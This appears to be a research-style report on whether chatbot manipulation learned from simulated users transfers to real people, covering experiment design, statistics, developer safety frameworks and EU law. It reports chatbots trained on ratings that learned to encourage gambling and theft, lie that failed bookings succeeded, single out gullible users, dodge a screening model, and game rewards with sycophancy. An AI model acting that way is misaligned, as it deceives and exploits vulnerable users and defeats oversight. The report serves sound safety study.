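| Anthropic | Four written prompts | Immediately |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, main comparisons | Eight written strategies | Immediately, and after a month for GPT-4o |
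| Hackenburg and colleagues, reply selection | A search using a model fitted to people | Immediately |
| Sabour and colleagues | Assigned objectives and known psychological strategies | After the conversation |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Written instructions | Immediately |

There is strong evidence that chatbots can influence people, but very little on whether training against a simulated conversation partner finds strategies that do.

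### How to test a simulated strategy

A researcher could test the gym chatbot's odd closing line, "The customer thinks it over and decides to stay", without costing anyone a membership fee. Participants could choose between a $5 coffee voucher and a $5 book voucher, with the chatbot promoting one at random. About half would choose the promoted voucher even if the chatbot had no influence, and anyone it did sway would lose very little.

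The researcher would first train the chatbot on simulated participants making the same choice, because a transfer ratio requires both effects to come from the same task. Suppose the chatbot again learns to end with a line announcing the participant's decision. The researcher would then randomly assign people to three groups. One talks to the chatbot as it was before this training, one to the trained chatbot, and one to the trained chatbot with the closing line deleted. These are some of the possible results, as the share of participants who choose the promoted voucher:

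| | Before training | After training | After training, line deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated participants | 50% | 95% | 51% |
| People, if nothing transfers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| People, if the line works on them too | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| People, if only the rest of the message works | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The researcher needs the first group to tell what the training added to the chatbot's ordinary persuasiveness. Without the third group, a result of 60% might look like proof that people respond to the line. In the last row, the line is an artifact, and the simulation also missed a real effect of the rest of the message.

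The researcher should publish the main outcome and the analysis plan before collecting data. Someone who measures ten independent outcomes and reports the best one has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding a "significant" effect when there is none. A person can recognize a trick and still fall for it, so it is useful to measure recognition and behavior separately. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a preregistered experiment on warning people about scripted manipulative messages, measured whether participants flagged a suspicious message, whether they followed the chatbot's steering, and how much manipulation they noticed overall.

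The researcher could offer the choice again a month later, without a chatbot, to see whether the effect lasts. Testing tactics that depend on trust requires repeated conversations, as in *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of how personalized chatbots affect people's willingness to share information and accept advice.

Follow-up conflicts with debriefing. If the researcher explains the deception immediately, the follow-up measures how it affects people who know about it. Waiting a month to explain leaves participants deceived for longer, which may be acceptable when the deception concerns a voucher but not when it concerns medical advice. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants at the end of the session with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood.

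The plan also needs rules for stopping early, for example if a set number of participants report distress or the chatbot makes a claim outside an approved list. The chatbot should not keep learning during the test, because it could develop a tactic nobody has reviewed. If the researcher wants to stop as soon as the results look convincing, the plan should set a stricter threshold for early checks, since checking the data repeatedly produces more false positives.

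### How many people the test needs

Suppose the researcher wants to detect an increase from 50% to 60% in the share of people who choose the promoted voucher. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. So

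n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.1² ≈ 385

or 1,155 people for the three groups. The simulated effect was 45 points, so this test would usually detect a transfer ratio of 10/45, about 0.22, or higher. If the two groups came out exactly equal, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about 7 points in each direction, which leaves room for a transfer ratio of up to 0.16.

The follow-up needs more people. If 40% of a 10-point effect remained after a month, roughly as in Hackenburg's experiment, the researcher would need about 2,440 people per group to detect the remaining 4 points, plus extra to replace those who don't return.

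Even large studies can be too small for some outcomes. In Akbulut's policy experiment, 14.7% of people offered to donate part of their bonus after talking to the Gemini told to manipulate, compared with 12.1% of those who read the cards. The difference was not statistically significant. By the same formula, reliably detecting a difference of that size would have taken about 2,700 people per group, and the study had about 1,200.

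### The people a trial leaves out

Experiments like these usually exclude the people most at risk, for good ethical reasons. Suppose a chatbot's pressure has no effect on healthy volunteers but would persuade many people in a manic episode to spend their savings. A trial on healthy volunteers would correctly find no effect, but a company that took this as evidence that the chatbot was safe for everyone would be misled, just as it would be by a simulator with no vulnerable users.

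Without the exclusions, an ordinary sample would still include too few people with possible signs of psychosis or mania to study. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% of users per week, a trial of 1,155 people would include fewer than one on average, and even a study as large as Akbulut's would include about seven. Researchers could deliberately recruit enough such people, but that would expose them to the harm the exclusions are meant to prevent.

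Ethics also limits which tactics researchers can test. Anthropic, for example, considers it unacceptably dangerous to run a real disinformation campaign to see whether it works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists ethical concerns among the obstacles to realistic tests of manipulation, and notes that researchers know little about whether AI is as good at instilling false beliefs as true ones. Researchers therefore tend to test mild tactics on resilient people when the stakes are low. Positive results are still informative, but researchers can infer little from negative results about how a severe tactic would affect someone in crisis.

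### Evidence from outside a trial

Records of real conversations include vulnerable people and tactics that no ethics committee would approve. But nobody assigned those people to their conversations, so cause and effect are hard to separate, as with heavy use and loneliness in the study by Fang and colleagues. Chat records also seldom show what a person did afterwards. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), which compares ways of studying people's long-term interactions with AI, adds that existing data are also limited because people behave differently when they know someone is recording them and because many studies are short.

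Another option is to test a milder version, in which the gym asks three polite questions before letting a customer cancel, rather than forty. This is safe enough to randomize, but the researcher then has to guess the effect of the other thirty-seven. If customers start to tire only after the tenth question, a test with three won't show it. Using a simulator to estimate the effect of forty questions would bring back the original problem, because there would be no data from real customers to support its predictions.

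Researchers can also use natural experiments, in which something outside their control changes how a system treats people. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is a possible example, because the company withdrew it within days. Comparing users' decisions before, during and after the update could reveal effects on people whom no trial would recruit. But the update changed several things at once, the news coverage may have made users more cautious, and a few days is too short for dependence to develop. OpenAI would also have to share the conversation records, and researchers would need a way to link them to what users did next.

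## What a simulated finding of manipulation proves

In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation. The researchers did not test the chatbots on real people. Their experiment is strong evidence for one claim about manipulation but no evidence for other claims that are easily confused with it.

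### Training on simulated thumbs-up

The chatbot began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. After each reply, a second language model predicted how the user would rate it from 1 to 10. Out of every 160 conversations, the ten with the highest ratings counted as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down. An algorithm called KTO then made the chatbot more likely to write replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations and less likely to write replies like those in the thumbs-down ones, and a new round of conversations began.

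Williams and colleagues ran this training separately in four settings.

| Setting | What raised the simulated user's rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user struggles with a habit such as gambling or drug use | Approval of the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking: a user wants a ticket, but the booking tool always fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
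| Advice: a user wonders whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics: a user asks about a political issue | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree with even extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked whether she could take medicine from work and sell it. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice. Before training, the chatbot had behaved well in almost every setting. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

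At first, every simulated user was gameable. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues mixed gameable and non-gameable users in that setting. The chatbot read background notes, written by another language model, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on it and that the others made their own decisions. The instructions for predicting ratings also differed, so that in conversations about overspending, gameable users wanted the chatbot to approve and the others wanted it to tell them to stop. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

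The chatbot could target gameable users even without the word "gullible" in the notes. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the gameable users even faster. In another follow-up, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only as the conversation went on. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

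The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tested had mixed results. Mixing ordinary safety training into every round did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to screen harmful conversations out of the chatbot's training data often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics settings, screening removed much of the worst behavior, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and steered users away from making them instead.

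Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change in the chatbot's behavior. When 2% of the simulated users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Adding safety training improved the scores, but the chatbot still encouraged harmful habits.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their setup are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful actions that turn out well. They consider the simulated feedback plausible for "certain minorities of users" but don't present it as typical. Their stated goal was to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it does. Such a result is an existence proof, meaning it shows that something can happen under stated conditions.

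### Four claims

The argument from that result to a warning about real products goes through four claims, each of which needs its own premise.

| Claim | Extra premise | Support from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An incentive exists | Some users rate a harmful reply above a safe one, and the developer trains on ratings | True in the simulation, because the researchers set it up that way |
| Training can find it | The chatbot produces harmful replies often enough to learn from them, despite its safety training | Strong, for the models and methods tested |
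| Real users have the required susceptibility | Some people reward the same replies as the simulated users | None |
| The harm will be common or large | Such people are numerous or badly affected, they act on the replies, and the developer's safeguards fail | Very little, beyond showing that some safeguards can fail |

The second claim is only that training can find the harmful behavior. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted the therapy, advice and politics settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than the others, then calculated the rank correlation between that gap and model size.

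| Setting | Correlation between size and targeted harm |
|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 |
| Advice | +0.81 |
| Politics | +0.72 |

Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy but more in the other two settings. The difference between therapy and advice came partly from the chatbot's instructions. When Eshuijs and colleagues told the advice chatbot that it was a therapist, larger models no longer did more harm than smaller ones. The remaining difference shrank when the researchers also described gameable users as vulnerable in the notes and made both kinds of user write alike.

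Models could also earn high ratings without doing harm. In the therapy and advice settings, replies that asked the user a question tended to score higher, and some larger models earned high ratings with fairly harmless replies. Safety training seems to explain why those models did less harm, since two models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training did about as much harm in the therapy setting as the smallest safety-trained ones.

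The training method may matter too. Williams and colleagues selected the best and worst conversations from a large batch, so one unusual harmful reply could enter the training data if it earned a very high rating. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which gives a model less chance to learn from a kind of reply it almost never writes.

### Did the researchers assume the result?

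A skeptic could answer that Williams and colleagues found a vulnerability they had put into the simulator themselves. They instructed a model to simulate a user who wanted approval for overspending, rewarded the chatbot for pleasing that user, and got a chatbot that approves of overspending. They also made manipulation easier by telling the booking chatbot in its prompt that users can't see error messages and won't know about an error unless the chatbot mentions it.

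Williams and colleagues can reply that they wrote only the users' side. They didn't program the chatbot to single out gullible users or to raise doubts about a trip once the screening model started catching its lies, and they didn't arrange for safety training to fail. They also argue that the simulated users don't have to be typical, because a chatbot that can target 2% of its users needs only a small minority of real users who give feedback like theirs.

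The skeptic is right about the third claim. The users' preferences were an input to the experiment, so finding them in the simulation isn't evidence that real people have them. But the objection doesn't apply to the second claim, which is conditional: if some users reward harmful replies, training can teach a safety-trained chatbot to give them. That could have turned out to be false, because the chatbot might have kept refusing or treated all users alike.

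The screening model's failure is also a real finding, because GPT-4o-mini is a real safeguard. It let many of the subtler replies through even though its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. This doesn't show that those replies would please a real traveler. Someone who asks for a flight and gets remarks about the weather might well be annoyed, and in that case the trick exploits a flaw in the simulated user.

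The argument about a small minority needs one more condition, which is that the chatbot can recognize its members. Let q be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the chatbot can see. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by g with a gameable user and lowers it by l with anyone else. On average, the harmful reply pays only if

q × g > (1 − q) × l

If g and l are equal, q has to be above one half. When 2% of users are gameable, there are 49 other users for each gameable one, so a cue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. If the gain is ten times the loss, about five times as common is enough. In the experiment, the background notes and a favorite color were both nearly perfect cues. Real cues, such as a lonely tone or a message sent at 3 a.m., are probably much weaker, although a chatbot with a long memory of a user could combine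 many of them.

The assumptions are easier to accept in some settings than in others. The booking result requires only a user who can't see that the booking failed, and who might therefore thank the chatbot for saying it succeeded. The therapy result requires a user who would rather get approval than help. The assumptions behind the advice result are the hardest to accept, because a language model decided which replies would persuade the user to act, and the researchers decided that the user would be glad afterwards.

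### What an unrealistic model can teach

Philosophers of science face a similar puzzle about very simple models. Sjölin Wirling, in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, discusses a famous model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Circles and triangles start in random positions on a checkerboard. If fewer than a third of a piece's neighbors are of its own type, it moves to an empty square where at least a third are. The board soon divides into separate clusters, even though a piece will stay where it is when up to two-thirds of its neighbors are of the other type.

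Many philosophers think the model taught us something about cities, even though no city works like this. It counted against the idea that racial segregation must result from racist preferences by offering a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about. A how-actually explanation gives the real cause. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, adds that a model by itself only provides evidence for either kind of explanation and doesn't establish it.

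An unrealistic model is therefore most useful for refuting claims that something must happen or can't happen, because one counterexample is enough. Williams and colleagues supply counterexamples to two such claims, that safety training makes it impossible for a chatbot to learn to encourage drug use and that a chatbot with good sycophancy scores can't be manipulating anyone. Their experiment is better in this respect than Schelling's checkerboard, which contains no actual residents, because their chatbot, training algorithm and sycophancy tests were all real and only the users were simulated.

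The experiment is more like the checkerboard in how it represents users, and philosophers disagree about how much such a model can show. A common view is that a model shows something is possible if its imaginary world is credible in the way a good novel is. Sjölin Wirling objects that a coherent story can describe something impossible. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, the police arrest people for crimes that psychics have foreseen. The plot is coherent, but readers need some knowledge of the real world to tell that it couldn't happen.

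The same is true of simulated conversations. When the gym's chatbot writes "The customer thinks it over and decides to stay" and the simulated customer stays, the transcript is coherent. The researcher has to know about real customers to recognize that they wouldn't obey a stage direction. *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2022) argues more generally that researchers can't learn anything about a real target from such a model unless they add information about that target. That seems right for the third claim. Researchers need evidence about actual gamblers to show that some of them reward encouragement, however believable a simulated gambler may be.

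### Evidence from real users

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is part of that evidence. Its training reward came partly from real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

According to OpenAI's fuller account, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and none of the tests required for launch measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

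The episode supports the first two claims outside a simulation. Feedback from real users can favor agreeable replies, and a real company's training can push a model toward them. It also supports a mild version of the third claim, since people apparently liked the sycophantic model when they tried it. As in the simulated experiment, standard tests failed to catch the change.

But the OpenAI episode doesn't confirm the experiment's more alarming results. OpenAI has not reported that the model singled out vulnerable users or lied to them about what it had done. Because the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new reward would have caused the problem by itself. The accounts also don't show how many people took bad advice from the model. Williams and colleagues explain how the episode could have happened, and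 OpenAI's statements make it more likely that their explanation is part of the true one.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled test. Meta's chatbot lets people mark a reply with a heart, and only about 0.1% of replies get one. Researchers at Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained chatbots to score well on those predictions, while also rewarding helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned real users to a chatbot trained with no weight on hearts, a low weight or a higher one.

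Hearts became 9.7% more common with the low weight and 28% more common with the higher one, so a policy trained on a model of users did get more positive feedback from people. Its tone became more positive and bubbly, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. With too much weight on hearts, a chatbot could learn to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so a cheerful goodbye may prompt real users to leave one, or it may raise only the reward model's score. Han and colleagues treat it as a way of gaming the reward. Leaving a heart doesn't harm the user, so the increase in hearts doesn't show that training for feedback manipulates people.

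In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful replies in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They had language models classify the conversations to protect privacy. In 0.076% of them, Claude's replies had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

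In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs-up than average, including those with replies that took over users' moral judgments or personal decisions. Some people apparently reward replies that may be bad for them, as the third claim requires. However, people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and they may have liked something other than the harmful part of a reply.

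The study is also relevant to the fourth claim. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. Most of these are cases of potential harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, which Sharma and colleagues consider a likely underestimate. Because these rates describe one company's chatbot in one week, they don't predict the harm from a chatbot trained much harder on user ratings. They also don't show that training on user ratings caused the replies.

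### When a simulation finds nothing

If the gym trains its chatbot on simulated customers and it learns no manipulation, that is weak evidence of safety, as the four claims help to explain. The simulated customers may have lacked the relevant weakness, so the chatbot had no incentive to exploit it. Or the incentive may have existed, but training failed to find it. In either case, a manipulative strategy could still work on people.

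Williams and colleagues' experiments include failures of the second kind. When they trained on conversations of up to ten turns, they saw no significant increase in harm over conversations of one or two. But the training had become unstable, and they expect a better algorithm to make manipulation more effective, so they did not conclude that longer conversations are safe. In another test, the users' messages gave only faint clues about who was gameable. The chatbot struggled to tell which users were gameable after one message but had no trouble after two. A researcher who stopped at one message might have reported that a chatbot can't target users without obvious clues.

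The results of Eshuijs and colleagues could mislead in a similar way. Someone who tested only the therapy setting could have concluded that larger models are safer, but the larger models did more harm in the other two settings. Looking at how a model behaves before training wouldn't have helped much. Three models in the same family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed no sign of targeting in the therapy setting before training, but afterward the smallest exploited gameable users far more than the other two.

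Planting a known weakness in simulated users, such as customers who always give in to flattery, can reveal a failure of training as well as a weak probe. If the chatbot doesn't learn to exploit the weakness, the earlier negative result means very little. If the chatbot does learn to exploit it, the researcher still knows only that the training can find that weakness or one about as easy to exploit.

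A negative result can disprove a claim that manipulation is inevitable, just as a positive one can disprove a claim that it is impossible. Eshuijs and colleagues found that some models trained on gameable users did them little harm, so rewarding a chatbot for pleasing such users doesn't always make it harmful. To support a broader claim, the gym's researcher would have to report which weaknesses the simulated customers had, how strong they were, and how thoroughly the training searched for ways to exploit them. The simulation can support the claim that the chatbot did not learn to exploit customers who were lonely or short of time in 300 rounds of training. Whether the chatbot manipulates customers in general also depends on every weakness that the simulation left out.

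## Using simulations in claims about manipulation risk

Some AI companies now check whether a new model could manipulate people before they release it. They differ in what they count as a sign of danger and in whether their tests involve real people.

### How developers test for manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. Lower alert thresholds are meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. Google DeepMind still describes the manipulation level as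 exploratory in the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two tests. In the first, a chatbot played a user who had to make a decision, and the researchers counted how often Gemini used manipulative tactics. In the second, 610 people either talked to a chatbot or read flashcards, and the researchers measured changes in their opinions and their willingness to donate or sign a petition. The company relied mainly on the second test because the first can't show whether manipulation attempts succeed.

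Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did not influence people significantly more. On most measures, both models influenced people more than the flashcards did. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not close to the alert threshold. If the company had tested the models only on simulated users, it might have reported that the new model was more dangerous.

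The comparison between the two models is only moderately reassuring. Even if 421 people talked to each model, the most the reported group sizes allow, the study would often have missed a difference of less than about 10 percentage points in the share who changed their minds. The researchers also told Gemini to persuade people and offered it manipulative tactics, because the threshold concerns deliberate misuse. They did not train it on users' reactions, so the tests could not show what a chatbot might learn from thumbs-up ratings.

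In the later study, Akbulut and colleagues used four simple types of simulated user, which combined high or low expertise with high or low resistance to advice. None of the descriptions mentioned loneliness, illness or a lack of money. The less resistant users were also instructed to tend to accept the chatbot's suggestions, which partly decided the outcome in advance.

Google DeepMind has since expanded this part of its safety reports. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 14 pages on harmful manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro, and includes independent external testing. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation.

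OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped tracking persuasion as one of the main risks in its Preparedness Framework. The first version, in 2023, tracked four risks, including persuasion. *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now handles persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also tests for some related harms, for instance by simulating long conversations about mental health.

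The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Manipulation fits some of these criteria poorly, because its effects are hard to measure and often build up slowly. But researchers can't ethically measure the worst kinds of manipulation on people, so a company that tracks only measurable risks may leave out manipulation when it is most dangerous. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to dropping persuasion and criticized the broader policy of defending only against threats that someone can describe in detail.

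Anthropic tested persuasion on people in 2024 and found that models were poor substitutes for human participants. The safety research organization FAR.AI later tested whether models would try to persuade a simulated listener of harmful ideas, in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 almost never tried to persuade on clearly harmful topics, and they refused 15 to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermine human control. Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost all requests, including requests to promote mass murder.

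That seems to conflict with an external test that Google DeepMind reported, in which Gemini 3 Pro rarely gave overtly harmful responses to about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. The two groups of testers probably asked for different things. Neither result shows whether the model's arguments would convince anyone.

### What European law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that do this by exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

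Article 5's harm standard is hard to test. For ethical reasons, Akbulut's participants could lose only small sums. A simulation can include a customer who loses her savings, but her decisions may not resemble a real customer's. The words "likely to cause" allow a regulator to act before anyone gets hurt, but Article 5 has no rule on whether a simulation can prove that harm is likely.

The act also requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to comply, and the chairs who led its drafting describe it as voluntary. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies that sign must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.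 They must keep assessing and reducing the risks until all are acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they must also develop scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world.

The code lists simulations and studies with human participants as possible evaluation methods. It requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that the results are a suitable guide to the model's behavior outside the test. A company can support this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. But the code has no specific standard for simulated users, such as how closely they must match people or which vulnerabilities they must have.

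Simulated users need to be realistic if the model's behavior depends on how users reply, as Gemini's use of manipulative cues probably did in Akbulut's experiments. In such cases, a company can't defend unrealistic simulated users by arguing that external validity concerns the model's behavior and not the user's.

### How much does a simulated warning prove?

Suppose the gym's researchers have 1,000 strategies for keeping customers, and 100 of them would work on real people. The simulator flags a strategy if more simulated customers stay. It flags 60% of the strategies that work on people and 20% of the rest.

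| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Works on people | 60 | 40 |
| Fails on people | 180 | 720 |
| Share that works | 60/240 = 25% | 40/760 ≈ 5% |

Three out of four flagged strategies are false alarms, mainly because so few strategies work on people. The simulator is still useful, because testing the 240 flagged strategies on people would find 60 that work, whereas testing 240 at random would find about 24. If only 1% of all strategies worked, however, a flagged strategy would have just a 3% chance of working on people.

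These figures assume that the simulator scores each strategy once. Training a policy is more like rewording a strategy until the simulator responds. Suppose that rewording doesn't change the effect on people, and that the simulator's errors are independent from one wording to the next. After k wordings, the chance that the simulator has flagged at least one is

1 − 0.4ᵏ for a strategy that works on people

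1 − 0.8ᵏ for one that doesn't

With five wordings, the simulator flags 99% of the strategies that work and 67% of those that don't, up from 20%. That gives 99 real discoveries and 605 false alarms, so only 14% of flagged strategies work. With enough wordings, the simulator flags almost everything, and a flagged strategy is no more likely to work than one chosen at random.

The researchers could be more careful by flagging a strategy only if at least three of the same five wordings succeed. The simulator would then flag 68% of the strategies that work on people and only 6% of the others, so a flagged strategy would work on people 57% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent across the wordings. If the simulated customers respond to any message that thanks them warmly, all five wordings may succeed in simulation even if none works on people.

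Now suppose that half of the 100 strategies that work on people rely on a weakness the simulated customers lack, such as tiredness. The simulator flags only 20% of these 50, the same rate as for strategies that don't work. With one wording, it now flags 40 of the 100, down from 60.

| Test | Working strategies flagged | Chance that a flagged strategy works | Chance that an unflagged strategy works |
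|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 60% | 25% | 5.3% |
| Any of five wordings | 99% | 14% | 0.3% |
| At least three of five wordings | 68% | 57% | 3.6% |
| One wording, weakness missing | 40% | 18% | 7.7% |
| Any of five wordings, weakness missing | 83% | 12% | 5.4% |

A researcher who tries five wordings and doesn't know about the missing weakness would estimate a 0.3% chance that an unflagged strategy works. The true chance is 5.4%, about 16 times as high. Trying more wordings has made the researcher much more confident, but the simulation still lacks the weakness. The 83% in the last row is also misleading, because many of those strategies are flagged only because of artifacts in their wording.

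### Who pays for a mistake?

Whether a 25% chance is high enough to act on depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that a strategy works on people, H the harm of leaving it in place if it does, and C the cost of removing it if it doesn't. Removing it is worthwhile on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

In the original example, the harm has to be more than three times the cost for a flagged strategy and more than 18 times the cost for an unflagged one.

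The gym and its customers would put different numbers into this formula. A developer pays for a false alarm directly, through a delayed release or extra engineering. False reassurance may cost the developer nothing at first, since any lawsuits or loss of trust come later, and a chatbot that pressures people into staying may even be profitable. A developer that counts only its own costs will therefore tend to demand too much proof before acting.

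A regulator that acts on a false alarm can keep a useful product from a whole market. If this happens repeatedly, companies and courts may take its next warning less seriously. If false reassurance leads a regulator to allow a harmful product, people may trust the product for that reason, and competitors may copy its methods.

For most users, a false alarm means a more cautious chatbot. This can do harm, for example if the chatbot stops encouraging people to quit smoking, but each person usually loses little. False reassurance can lead a few people to lose their savings or their health. A risk that would be unreasonable for someone in a manic episode might be reasonable for the average user, so a calculation based on average harm can favor most users while leaving the most vulnerable worse off.

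### Acting before human tests

The case for acting early is strongest when testing on people would be slow or unethical, because the chatbot keeps talking to customers in the absence of proof. Google DeepMind already accepts this principle for severe risks, adding safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level. It could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for help with weapons, but further analysis showed that the model had not.

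The case against acting early is that most warnings from simulations may be false, particularly after a long search. Engineers could spend months removing artifacts that never affected anyone, and the company might then advertise its chatbot as safer even though its effect on people had not changed. Developers might also remove legitimate persuasion along with the manipulation.

Manipulation may also cause harm more slowly than a weapon does, giving society time to defend itself. This is partly why Google DeepMind recommends against very costly protection from theft for highly manipulative models. The argument is reasonable for stolen models, but weaker as a reason to leave a suspect tactic in a chatbot. People can defend themselves only against manipulation they notice, and dependence on a chatbot may be hard to reverse by the time anyone measures it.

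The decision should depend on what the developer proposes to do. The gym can immediately stop its chatbot from inventing deadlines, because honest customer service doesn't require them. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harmful outcomes from harmful processes, and hold that trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if the attempt fails. On that view, the gym doesn't need to know whether false deadlines work before it bans them.

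A more expensive step, such as withdrawing the chatbot, needs better evidence. If the gym can test a harmless version of the tactic on people, it should usually do so first, and suspend the tactic in the meantime. If no ethical test is possible, the gym has to estimate p, H and C from the simulation and whatever is known about real customers, and state how uncertain those estimates are.

### What a report should disclose

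The gym could make its simulated finding about false deadlines checkable by publishing details like these:

| What to disclose | Example | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the user model | A language model fine-tuned on the gym's chats and told to play customers, with the instructions attached | Whether the instructions told customers how to react |
| Range of the fitted data | 20,000 cancellation requests, with one to three staff messages each | That a result for fifty messages would be extrapolation |
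| Optimization pressure | 300 rounds of training, with the best 5 of 2,000 strategies reported | How much the search may have exaggerated the effect |
| Results on other simulators | 72% stay with this simulator, and 66%, 70% and 62% with three others | Whether the effect depends on one model's quirks |
| Vulnerabilities excluded | Tiredness, dependence on the chatbot and mental illness | Which harms the simulation could not have found |
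| Human tests | None with customers so far | That the size of the effect on people is unknown |

The gym should also report the baseline, the share of simulated customers who stay when the chatbot does nothing special. If it tried several simulators and chose one, it should include the results from the others, since the choice may have favored a dramatic or reassuring finding.

Akbulut and colleagues provide much of this information, including the descriptions of their simulated users and separate results for simulated and real participants.

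Publishing the most effective messages in full could help scammers, and a developer could train its next model to avoid those exact messages without making it less manipulative. The gym could instead publish the kinds of tactics it found and give the exact wording only to independent auditors.

Auditors also need the results of tests that found no sign of manipulation. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments when it concludes that a model has reached a critical level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public. A model that seemed safe only because the simulated users lacked a weakness that real people have would not trigger that warning.
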